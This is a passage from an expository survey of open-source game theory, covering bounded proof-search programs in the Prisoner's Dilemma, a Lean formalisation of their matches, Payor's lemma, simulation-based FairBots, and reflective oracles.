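Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CupodBot(k) defect against each other for large k, just as they would with unlimited searches. This may be surprising because CupodBot, unlike DupocBot, cooperates when its search fails, so the regress argument would predict cooperation. Their proof is the same as for DupocBot, with p(k) as "CupodBot(k) defects against its copy".

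They compare CupodBot to institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection. Greater openness could lead both institutions to defect. They suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings first consider adopting policies like DupocBot's.

### A concrete proof system, checked by machine

These theorems cover any theory that meets the assumptions about length. But the outcome of a match can depend on whether a particular proof has k symbols or k + 1, which can be determined only in a completely specified system. Duclaux and colleagues supply one, called S from here on.

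S extends PA with two constants, one for cooperation and one for defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. A proof is a tree of steps, and its length is the total number of symbols in all the steps. So only finitely many proofs have length at most k, and no proof is shorter than the sentence it proves.

They formalised S, the programs and the results in Lean 4. The work took about two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The human researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean's proof checker accepts only valid proofs, regardless of who wrote them. It cannot check whether a definition captures what the researchers intended, so readers still have to examine ten basic definitions,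 including those of proof length and of what a program plays. Readers must also trust the library of mathematical logic that the project builds on.

About 96,000 of the lines, or roughly 60 per cent, concern how many symbols S needs to verify its own proofs. The first stage of the project proved the bounded form of Löb's theorem, and cooperation between copies of DupocBot, only by assuming that S can do this in few enough symbols. The next stage removed that assumption by showing that if φ has a proof of n symbols, S can prove that such a proof exists using a number of symbols that is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16.

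That is much weaker than the linear cost assumed in 2022, but it is enough, because the argument applies self-verification only to proofs whose length is some power of log₂ k, and any fixed power of log₂ k is far smaller than k once k is large enough. The required k can be very large, though. Even if every constant were 1, (log₂ k)¹⁶ would exceed k for every k from 3 to 3 × 10³². The true cost may be much lower, since degree 16 is only an upper bound.

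### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot(k) meets CupodBot(k), DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. A symmetry argument supports this conjecture but does not prove it. Exchanging C and D in one program gives the other, so they should take opposite actions, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. However, exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them in the proof checker. If statements about defection took slightly more symbols than statements about cooperation, one program might find a proof just within its limit while the corresponding proof for the other program was too long.

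Duclaux and colleagues designed S to make the symmetry exact. The two action constants do not appear in PA's axioms, and S includes its axiom about them in both orders. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. They call this operation transposition.

Sentences about programs need extra care, because they must refer to programs by number, and exchanging the constants would leave an ordinary Gödel number unchanged. Each program's name is therefore an expression that computes its code from the two constants. Exchanging the constants in DupocBot(k)'s name gives CupodBot(k)'s name. The outcome of the match then follows:

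1. DupocBot(k) searches for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k).
2. Transposing this statement gives "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is the statement that CupodBot(k) tries to prove.
3. One statement has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when the other does, so the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. DupocBot would then have found a proof of a false statement, which is impossible because S is sound.
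5. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs used earlier, DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns −1. This holds for every k, whereas the results from the bounded form of Löb's theorem hold only when k is above a threshold. Both programs search for proofs of true statements, which S can prove for any particular k, but only in more than k symbols. A theory that defined cooperation as 0 and defection as 1 would lack the exact symmetry, so this argument would not cover it.

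### Programs that look for implications

DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, regardless of what DupocBot itself does. Critch and colleagues also consider CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves the implication "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When two copies of CIMCIC play each other, a proof that both cooperate can be turned into a proof of the implication by adding a few lines, so such a proof would make both cooperate. The bounded theorem, applied with a limit of k/2 to leave room for the extra lines, then shows that the two copies cooperate for large k. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot and is unexploitable.

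DIMCID is meant to guard against exploitation. It defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues stated, in the answer to an exercise, that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues show that this is wrong, because DIMCID defects against any opponent once k is large enough.

In ordinary logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is therefore true whatever the opponent does. So a short proof that DIMCID defects would give DIMCID a proof of the implication, which would make it defect. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID does defect. This argument holds for any opponent, even though the code was supposed to make DIMCID's choice depend on the opponent.

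The correction also settles another of the 2022 open problems. DIMCID always defects for large k, so DupocBot can never prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect when they meet.

### Which matches remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed matches among twelve programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and CIMCIC, with both players given the same limit k. They decided 69 of the 78 pairings, which include each program against its own copy. For the other nine, they proved how the outcome depends on an unsettled question about the length of proofs. Four of the nine involve DupocBot, and the other five involve CIMCIC.

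One of the nine is DupocBot against DBot. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent did. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. If DupocBot can prove in k symbols that DBot cooperates, it cooperates too. Otherwise it defects and exploits DBot.

But DBot cooperates only because DupocBot's search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot must therefore prove that a search of length k fails, and it has only k symbols to do so. Proving that a search fails is harder than proving that one succeeds, because a failed search produces no proof that can be checked line by line.

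A proof that a search failed can be longer than the search limit, as a program called AntiBot shows. AntiBot looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Such a proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so it would prove a false statement, which soundness rules out. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. This means that "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of at most k symbols. If S could always prove within k symbols that a search of length k had failed, it would have such a proof. AntiBot plays much the same role here as Gödel's sentence G does for unlimited proofs.

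AntiBot shows only that some failures take a long proof to certify. The failure that matters for DBot might still have a short proof, depending on how hard it is for S to prove a limited form of its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to any single Con(n), because S can prove each one by a finite check, though that proof could be very long.

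A contradiction in S of slightly fewer than k symbols would yield a proof of every sentence of modest length, including "DefectBot cooperates with DupocBot", and DupocBot's search would find that proof. So if S had a proof of at most k symbols that the search against DefectBot fails, a few more lines would turn it into a proof that S has no contradiction of about k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that in each of the nine undecided matches, if the program finds the proof it needs, S can likewise prove Con(n) in about n symbols, where n is close to k.

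They do not know whether S has proofs of Con(n) that short. They cite a lower bound, from unpublished 1979 work by Harvey Friedman and a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák, of n^ε symbols for a proof of Con(n), where ε is a fixed number greater than 0. If ε were 1/2, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would need at least 1,000 symbols, so the bound would not rule out a proof much shorter than a million symbols. A proof of 2n symbols would not help, because DupocBot would reach its length limit halfway through.

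In its published tables, the team assumes that the programs do not find these proofs, but none of its theorems depends on this assumption. If the programs do find them, DupocBot and DBot both cooperate. The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC, one of the 2022 open problems, depends on two such proofs, and three outcomes remain possible: both programs cooperate, both defect, or CupodBot cooperates while CIMCIC defects.

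### PrudentBot with a limit

The unbounded PrudentBot avoided a similar difficulty by using PA+1 to check that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues defined one that makes both checks in S, each with limit k. It defects against CooperateBot, as intended, but whether it cooperates with a copy of itself depends on the length of proofs of Con(n).

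The following table gives the outcomes for large k, with the row program's action first. "Open" means the outcome depends on this unsolved problem.

| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | DIMCID | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, C | C, C | D, D | Open |
| **CupodBot** | C, D | D, D | Open | D, D | Open |
| **CIMCIC** | C, C | Open | C, C | D, D | Open |
| **DIMCID** | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
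| **PrudentBot** | Open | Open | Open | D, D | Open |

If the required proofs are too long, the bounded PrudentBot does not achieve mutual cooperation with any of the 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested it against, including itself. It would still exploit CooperateBot, but it would no longer cooperate with FairBot-like programs, an ability that made the original attractive. If the proofs are short enough, it cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and a copy of itself.

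The difficulty comes partly from requiring every search to use S. A theory that adds the consistency of S as an axiom could prove Con(n) for any particular n by substituting n into that axiom. The proof would take only about log₂ n symbols plus a fixed number, but the programs in this library cannot search such a theory.

### How large must k be?

For two copies of DupocBot, the bounded theorem guarantees cooperation above a threshold that nobody has calculated. The threshold is unknown even for DupocBot against CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that S proves, for all k at once, that CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k). The completeness theorem guarantees that a proof exists but gives no estimate of its length, so they can conclude only that DupocBot(k) finds a proof when k is large enough.

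If S proves □P → P, then by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Levine asks, in general, how many symbols the shortest proof of P might require if S proves □P → P in k symbols. The answer may depend on k and on the length of P. A polynomial upper bound with explicit constants would let designers calculate how much proof search to allow.

As a first case, he proposes calculating a threshold for two copies of DupocBot(k) in one specific system. This would involve establishing the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then using a "repaired cooperation argument". Internal domination may refer to a step like the second one in the proof above, where the combined proof must be shorter than k for all large k and S must be able to prove this. S can easily do so for simple limits such as √k, but one computable function can outgrow another without S being able to prove it. It is unclear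 from the problem as stated what needed repair, or whether it was this step.

The Lean proof shows, with every step checked, that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate in S when k is above some threshold. This basic result no longer depends on the earlier argument, so the repair is less important for it. The Lean proof does not calculate the threshold, and it covers only matches between programs with equal limits, so it does not replace Critch's theorem about programs with different limits.

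Cooperation could be fast even if the threshold is very large. S has a single proof that DupocBot's copies cooperate for all large k, so the proof for a particular k has a fixed part plus a part that grows only with log₂ k. A program with a good search method could set k far above the threshold and still find the proof early. The large limit would slow it down mainly when it met an opponent whose cooperation it could not prove. However, the length of the fixed part is also unknown, and it could be too long to find in practice.

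Levine suggests starting with experiments in a weak proof system. Researchers could write out two simple programs in full, run the bounded searches, and record the smallest k at which the programs cooperate. Repeating this for a family of programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. Critch and colleagues propose the more general goal of developing a version of the modal logic GL that tracks each proof's length. With it, the program that calculates matches between unbounded modal agents could also report how large a limit each agent needs.

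## Can programs cooperate without Löb's theorem?

A program can also predict its opponent by running the opponent's code instead of searching for a proof. But two programs that simply run each other never finish. The chain of simulations stops only if some program in it acts without running another.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

Caspar Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

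When two copies play, every simulated program has the same chance of ending the chain. The one that ends it cooperates, the program that ran it copies that action, and each earlier program does the same, so both players cooperate. If ε is 0.05, a chain contains 20 programs on average, counting the first. Chains can be any length, but only about 0.6 per cent contain more than 100 programs.

With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating always costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent expects

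3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + q(2 − 3ε).

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with q, its probability of cooperating. With ε = 0.05, for example, the opponent earns 0.15 by always defecting, 1.075 by cooperating half the time, and 2 by always cooperating. Full cooperation is therefore its best reply, so two copies of the program form a program equilibrium.

Unlike FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it loses ε on average. No opponent can make it lose more, because its expected payoff is q(2 + ε) − ε, which is lowest when q is 0.

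*Robust program equilibrium* compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last action. Each level of simulation corresponds to a round. Oesterheld converts other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for one-shot games in the same way.

Simulation also works on programs that are hard to analyse. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, whereas a simulator only has to run it. According to Levine, proponents consider simulation more robust than the Löbian approach and less mind-bending. But simulation depends on the opponent being unable to tell it from the real game, since an opponent that could tell could cooperate in the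 simulation and defect in the game.

### More than two players

The program does not extend easily to three players. Suppose each program either acts without simulating or simulates both of the others. With ε = 0.05, it then starts 1.9 new simulations on average. The number of simulations tends to grow at every level, and the process has only about a 5 per cent chance of stopping.

Cooper and colleagues avoid this by making each program set a limit in advance on how deep its simulations can go. Every program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If this count, T, is 0, the program acts without running any simulations. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on shortened lists that leave out the first 1 to T numbers. A program with a shortened list gets a smaller count, so the simulations are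 never more than T levels deep. Their results form a history of earlier rounds, and the program can base its action on all of it.

Many of these simulations are duplicates. If the programs repeat them, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs stop with probability 1. If the programs store the results instead, n players need only n different simulations per round. For three players and ε = 0.05, the total is 57 simulations on average.

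A full history can show who defected first. In one example, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving each of the three players 3 units and keeping 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 units from one of them and give them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. If player 1's program simulated only one randomly chosen opponent, the simulation might show player 2 defecting but not whether player 2 was only punishing player 3. With a full history, player 1 can punish whoever defected first.

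Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, but player 1 takes away 3 if it detects the defection, and player 3 stops giving 3 if it does. Each detects the defection with probability at least 1 − ε, so player 2's expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε), which is more than 5 if ε is below 1/6.

### Why shared random numbers matter

Cooper and colleagues prove that if all the programs receive the same list of random numbers and ε is small enough, their simulation-based programs can reach any average payoffs that the game allows and that give each player strictly more than the other players could force them down to. This includes outcomes that require a joint random choice, such as tossing one coin to decide whose preferred option both players take. The programs also have private random numbers, but they can punish an opponent for using them.

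Without a shared list, programs cannot reach some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates divide 30 pieces of gold. If all of them cooperate, each gets 10. Pirate 1 can instead run off with 14, and the others can stop this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case all three get 9. With a shared list, the other two programs see the same history and hire the lawyer together, so Pirate 1 would get 9 by defecting instead of 10.

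With separate lists, pirate 1's program can defect with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same across all of one opponent's simulations. Each of the other two pirates then sees pirate 1 defect with probability 3/4, independently of what the other sees, so they both hire the lawyer with probability only 9/16, and pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 earns about 10.66. Either way, pirate 1 earns more than by cooperating.

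The problem is not specific to this design. Cooper and colleagues show that without shared random numbers, no programs that use one another's code only by running it can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. (Their proof excludes programs that punish a defector by refusing to stop.)

Separate lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of contributions, one from each player's action, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Programs can then support any payoffs that the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could limit that player to.

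Simulating an opponent more than once can also help. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, doubling it to $6. Player 2 then either keeps everything or makes the fair choice and returns $4. If player 1's program simulated player 2 once and sent the money only if the simulation chose fairly, player 2 could keep everything a quarter of the time and earn $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for always being fair. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both choose fairly, any chance of keeping everything lowers player 2's average below $2. Cooper and colleagues leave open which outcomes simulation can support without shared random numbers.

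### Programs from designers who do not confer

Two designers may both want cooperation but choose different methods. If a program that simulates its opponent could not cooperate with one that searches for proofs, both designers could earn 0, as with two CliqueBots whose code differs by a comma. Oesterheld (2022) proves that the ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

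Let F be the sentence "FairBot cooperates" and G the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate". PA proves □G → F from FairBot's code. It also proves F → G, because the ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot. So PA proves □G → G, and by Löb's theorem it proves G. FairBot finds this proof, so both programs cooperate. Simulation therefore does not remove the need for Löb's theorem when the other player relies on proofs.

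CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, is an exception. It doesn't need Löb's theorem when it plays the ε-grounded FairBot, because the implication follows directly from FairBot's code.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. This version cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05.

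Under these conditions, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium, so designers do not have to agree on a method in advance. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld mostly sets aside limits on proof length. These limits matter most for PrudentBot, because the outcomes of some matches involving its bounded version are still unknown.

### Payor's lemma

Programs can also base cooperation on proofs without using Löb's theorem. James Payor's lemma states that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x. Suppose x is the sentence "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) describes a group as trustworthy if □x → x holds, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group cooperates if it can verify its own trustworthiness. PA proves each line of the following argument.

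| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | Logic |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | D1 and D2, from line 1 |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | The lemma's hypothesis |
| 4 | □x → x | Logic, from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | D1, from line 4 |
| 6 | x | Logic, from lines 3 and 5 |

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence or D3. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) puts its length at about six lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof that uses Löb's theorem. The programs are still self-referential, because they refer to each other's code.

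### The Payorian FairBot

The program that fits the lemma is known as the Payorian FairBot. It cooperates if PA proves "if my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates". If A means that this program cooperates and B means that its opponent does, its code gives

A ↔ □(□A → B).

FairBot cooperates if it can prove unconditionally that its opponent cooperates (□B). CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation, A, implies its opponent's cooperation, B (□(A → B)). That proof can assume that CIMCIC cooperates, but not that CIMCIC's cooperation is provable.

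Two copies cooperate by Payor's lemma, since A and B are then the same sentence. The argument is almost as short for two Payorian FairBots with different code. A implies □B → A, so □A implies □(□B → A), which is the second program's condition for cooperating. PA therefore proves □A → B. By D1, it also proves □(□A → B), which is the first program's condition, so the first program cooperates. The same argument with the programs exchanged shows that the second cooperates too.

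A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* proves that this program is unexploitable. If A holds, PA can verify the successful search and so prove A. It can then also prove □A, and from □A and □A → B, it can prove B. So A implies □B, and if PA is sound, □B implies that the opponent cooperates.

The converse also holds, because a proof of B easily extends to a proof of □A → B. Any program that follows Payor's condition therefore also satisfies FairBot's. *Is there only one FairBot?* treats the two as equivalent, so with unlimited searches Payor's condition makes cooperation easier to prove but does not change the outcome of any match.

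The Payorian FairBot defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent. One reader worried that it might cooperate, because it cooperates whenever PA proves "If my cooperation is provable, my opponent cooperates", and this statement is trivially true if the program's cooperation is not provable. A proof in PA that its cooperation is unprovable would therefore make it cooperate even with DefectBot. But PA, if consistent, cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable.

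Limited proof searches need more care, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof up to some finite length. A commenter proposed a program that, for each length i up to a limit k, searches for a proof of at most i characters of the following statement: if there is a proof of at most i + C characters that the program cooperates, then its opponent cooperates. Here C is some constant. The commenter claimed that two such programs cooperate when both limits are large enough, but gave no full proof.

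*Is there only one FairBot?* also asks whether FairBot is the only unexploitable modal agent of rank 0 that cooperates with itself. A reply gives a counterexample, a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable if PA is sound, and its copies cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem. It is not equivalent to FairBot, because PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program.

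### Groups of programs

Payor's lemma extends easily to groups. Suppose each of three programs uses its own theory extending PA. Let E be the sentence "all three programs cooperate", and let □E mean that all three theories prove E. Each program cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E, the statement that if all three theories prove E, then all three programs cooperate.

If all three theories prove □E → E, all three programs cooperate, so E holds. This implication is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma, with □ now meaning "provable in all three theories". The lemma's proof still works, because D1 and D2 hold for this kind of provability too. So PA proves E, and all three programs cooperate. The same argument works for any finite number of programs.

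FairBot-like programs can also cooperate in groups, but the proof has to account for what each program proves about what the others prove. Both kinds of group can be fragile. For example, if one member of the Payorian group always defects, E is false and the others defect too, although two of them might have gained by cooperating without the third.

### Replacing proof with high probability

An agent may be confident, without a proof, that another will cooperate. Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem does not adapt well to such uncertainty. Whether agents cooperate can depend on whether they use PA or PA+1, even though the choice should hardly matter to someone who is confident that both are sound.

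By Löb's theorem, PA proves □x → x only if it proves x. The corresponding claim about probability is false, because someone can be confident that their belief about x is accurate while thinking x unlikely.

Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) adapts the proof of Payor's lemma to probabilities. Here, □x means that x has a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9. D2 then fails, because x and x → y can each have probability 0.92 while y has a probability of only 0.84. The proof of Löb's theorem requires D2, but the proof of Payor's lemma requires only the weaker rule that if the theory proves x → y, it also proves □x → □y. This rule is reasonable because y should be at least as probable as anything that provably implies it.

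The proof also requires that whenever the theory proves a statement, it proves that the statement has a probability above the threshold. With these two rules, the six lines above remain valid without changes. Suppose each program in a group cooperates if it assigns probability above 0.9 to the statement "if every program assigns probability above 0.9 to everyone cooperating, then everyone will cooperate". If the theory can prove that the programs work this way and that their probabilities obey the two rules, it proves that they all cooperate.

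Demski had not confirmed that the assumptions were reasonable. No program can compute fully coherent probabilities for arithmetic, so a real agent might break either rule on some sentences. The lemma also starts from a proved statement about how the agents behave, and it does not cover agents that are uncertain about one another's code. In May 2026, *Payor's Lemma*, a reference page, still described a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

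Demski also wants a general method for making decisions. The Payorian condition assumes that the designers have already decided which action counts as cooperation, and he had not found a satisfactory way to make an agent choose among arbitrary outcomes by similar reasoning.

### An argument with Kripke frames

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) proves the result for two programs using the trees used earlier to decide theorems of GL, which are a kind of Kripke frame. Suppose the first program defects at some node, so A is false there. By its code, □A → B is false at some higher node, where □A is true and B is false. Since B is false at that node, the second program's code requires a still higher node where A is false. But □A is true at the middle node, so A is true at every node above it. This is a contradiction, so both programs cooperate.

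The argument uses two levels above the starting node, while the author's version for the ordinary FairBot used four. The author found two levels more natural because they correspond to imagining an opponent who is imagining you.

The author then tried to design a Payorian PrudentBot. It would cooperate if its opponent cooperates given a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, and defects given a proof that PrudentBot defects. In the discussion, the author concluded that this design seemed to fail against the Payorian FairBot. Showing that FairBot defects in the second case requires the consistency of PA, which PrudentBot would have to establish inside its own proof rather than assume from outside. The original PrudentBot avoids this problem by using PA+1 for one of its checks.

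A commenter suggested an alternative called SharkBot, which is meant to defect against opponents that would cooperate even if SharkBot's defection were provable. Another commenter preferred it for agents with limited time. If SharkBot cannot finish checking whether it can defect without losing the opponent's cooperation, it cooperates, whereas the proposed PrudentBot defects and may needlessly lose a willing partner. The commenter who suggested SharkBot expected it to cooperate with copies of itself but did not prove this.

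### Simulation and proof compared

*Acausal normalcy*, another post by Critch, argues that writing out proofs takes much less computation than simulation, because a nested argument can support itself in a fixed number of steps. But an agent first has to find the proof, and nobody has calculated how large a search DupocBot needs. The computation needed for simulation is easier to predict when the opponent's running time is known. If the opponent is a slow proof searcher, however, the simulator has to run that search too.

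| Program | Does it stop? | Random numbers | Cost | Exploitability | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-grounded FairBot | With probability 1 against its copy | Its own | 1/ε program runs on average against its copy | Loses at most ε on average | Two |
| Programs of Cooper and colleagues | With probability 1 against one another | Its own, but a shared list supports more outcomes | n(1 − ε)/ε stored simulations on average for n players | Depends on the strategy it follows | Any number |
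| DupocBot(k) | Always | None | A proof search up to length k, with an unknown threshold for cooperation | None, if its theory is sound | Two |
| Payorian FairBot | Only with a limited search | None | A short argument for cooperation, but no worked-out bound on the search | None, if its theory is sound | Any number |

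## Can agents hold accurate beliefs about rivals as powerful as themselves?

Agents that cannot read each other's source code must learn about each other from experience. An ideal Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how its surroundings behave, gives each a probability, and revises these probabilities as it observes more. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the learner's predictions become accurate. But if its surroundings include another learner of the same kind, the true hypothesis is usually missing, because an ideal Bayesian learner tends to be more complex than any hypothesis in its own set.

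Suppose the set contains every strategy that a program can compute. Any computable predictor fails against some strategy in this set, because an opposing program could run the predictor on the game so far and take whichever action it rates as less likely. A predictor that can learn every computable strategy therefore cannot be computable itself, and if two such predictors meet, neither is among the other's hypotheses. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learning agent, considers every computable environment but is not computable, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI.

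### The grain of truth

In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a known game forever, see each other's moves, and always choose what is best given their beliefs. They showed that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

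Meeting the condition requires a set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the set they face. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All but one of the strategies in the set cooperate until a particular round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. The remaining strategy defects only after the opponent does, and then for ever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems too likely to defect soon, and then to defect for ever. That reply is also in the set. Two such players either cooperate for ever or, from some round on, both defect for ever.

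Adding tit for tat to the set breaks the grain of truth property, because the best replies then fall outside the set. Until 2015, researchers knew of only small sets with this property, and several theorems suggested that large ones were impossible.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, introduced an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device. The programs can toss coins, so their outputs may be random. A question consists of a program M and a fraction p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. If M is certain to stop and output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle obeys three rules:

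- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or choose at random.

The more familiar halting oracle determines whether ordinary programs stop. It can be used to predict them but not, in general, programs that consult a halting oracle themselves, so it would not be enough for agents to predict rivals as powerful as themselves.

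The third rule makes self-reference possible. Consider a program that queries an oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the answer should have been yes.

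Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, and the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would have to be 1. If q is above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so q would have to be 0. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random.

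By varying p, a program can estimate another program's output probability to any chosen accuracy, but it cannot establish that the probability is exactly equal to a given value. The 2013 reflection scheme for probabilities avoided the liar paradox through a similar limit on self-knowledge.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof, like the one for the 2013 scheme, uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It starts with a guess made up of two infinite lists. One gives the probability that each program outputs 1, and the other gives the probability that the oracle answers yes to each question. The proof then defines which revisions of a guess are acceptable:

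1. The revised probability of answering yes is 1 if the guessed output probability is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, any value is acceptable.
2. The revised output probability of a program follows from its next step. If the program stops, the value is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If it tosses a fair coin, the value is the average of the guesses for the two ways it could continue. If it consults the oracle, the average is weighted by the guessed probability of each answer.

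A guess that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. The guesses and their acceptable revisions meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so such a guess exists. Without the freedom in the first rule, the probability of answering yes would jump from 0 to 1 at p. There might then be no self-consistent guess, because it could require a probability in between, as it does for the program that does the opposite of the answer.

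Fallenstein and colleagues also give an algorithm for answering some finite sets of questions. If the programs ask the oracle only questions in the set, and only a limited number of times, the algorithm can construct a game whose Nash equilibria supply the answers.

### Matching pennies

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's designer writes a test program that outputs 1 with probability

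(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2,

which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The test program works by simulating the agent's surroundings, including any other agents. But each of those agents only consults the oracle once and then acts, so there is no infinite regress.

In matching pennies, each of two players chooses heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. No pair of definite choices is stable, because the loser would always prefer to switch. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability x and player 2 with probability y. With heads as action 1, the formula gives these results:

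| | Utility of heads | Utility of tails | Probability that the test program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | y | 1 − y | y |
| **Player 2** | 1 − x | x | 1 − x |

If y were above 1/2, player 1 would always choose heads. Player 2 would then always choose tails, which would make y equal to 0. If y were below 1/2, player 1 would always choose tails and player 2 would always choose heads, making y equal to 1. So y must be 1/2, and similar reasoning gives x = 1/2. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The agents' choices are random only because the oracle's answers are random.

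Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and actions, so they defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating always earns 1 less than defecting, or 1/4 less once the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If action 1 is cooperation, the test program outputs 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8, so the oracle must answer no. They defect even against an exact copy of themselves, because they follow causal decision theory, which compares actions by their effects and treats the other player's choice as fixed.

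### What the choice of oracle settles

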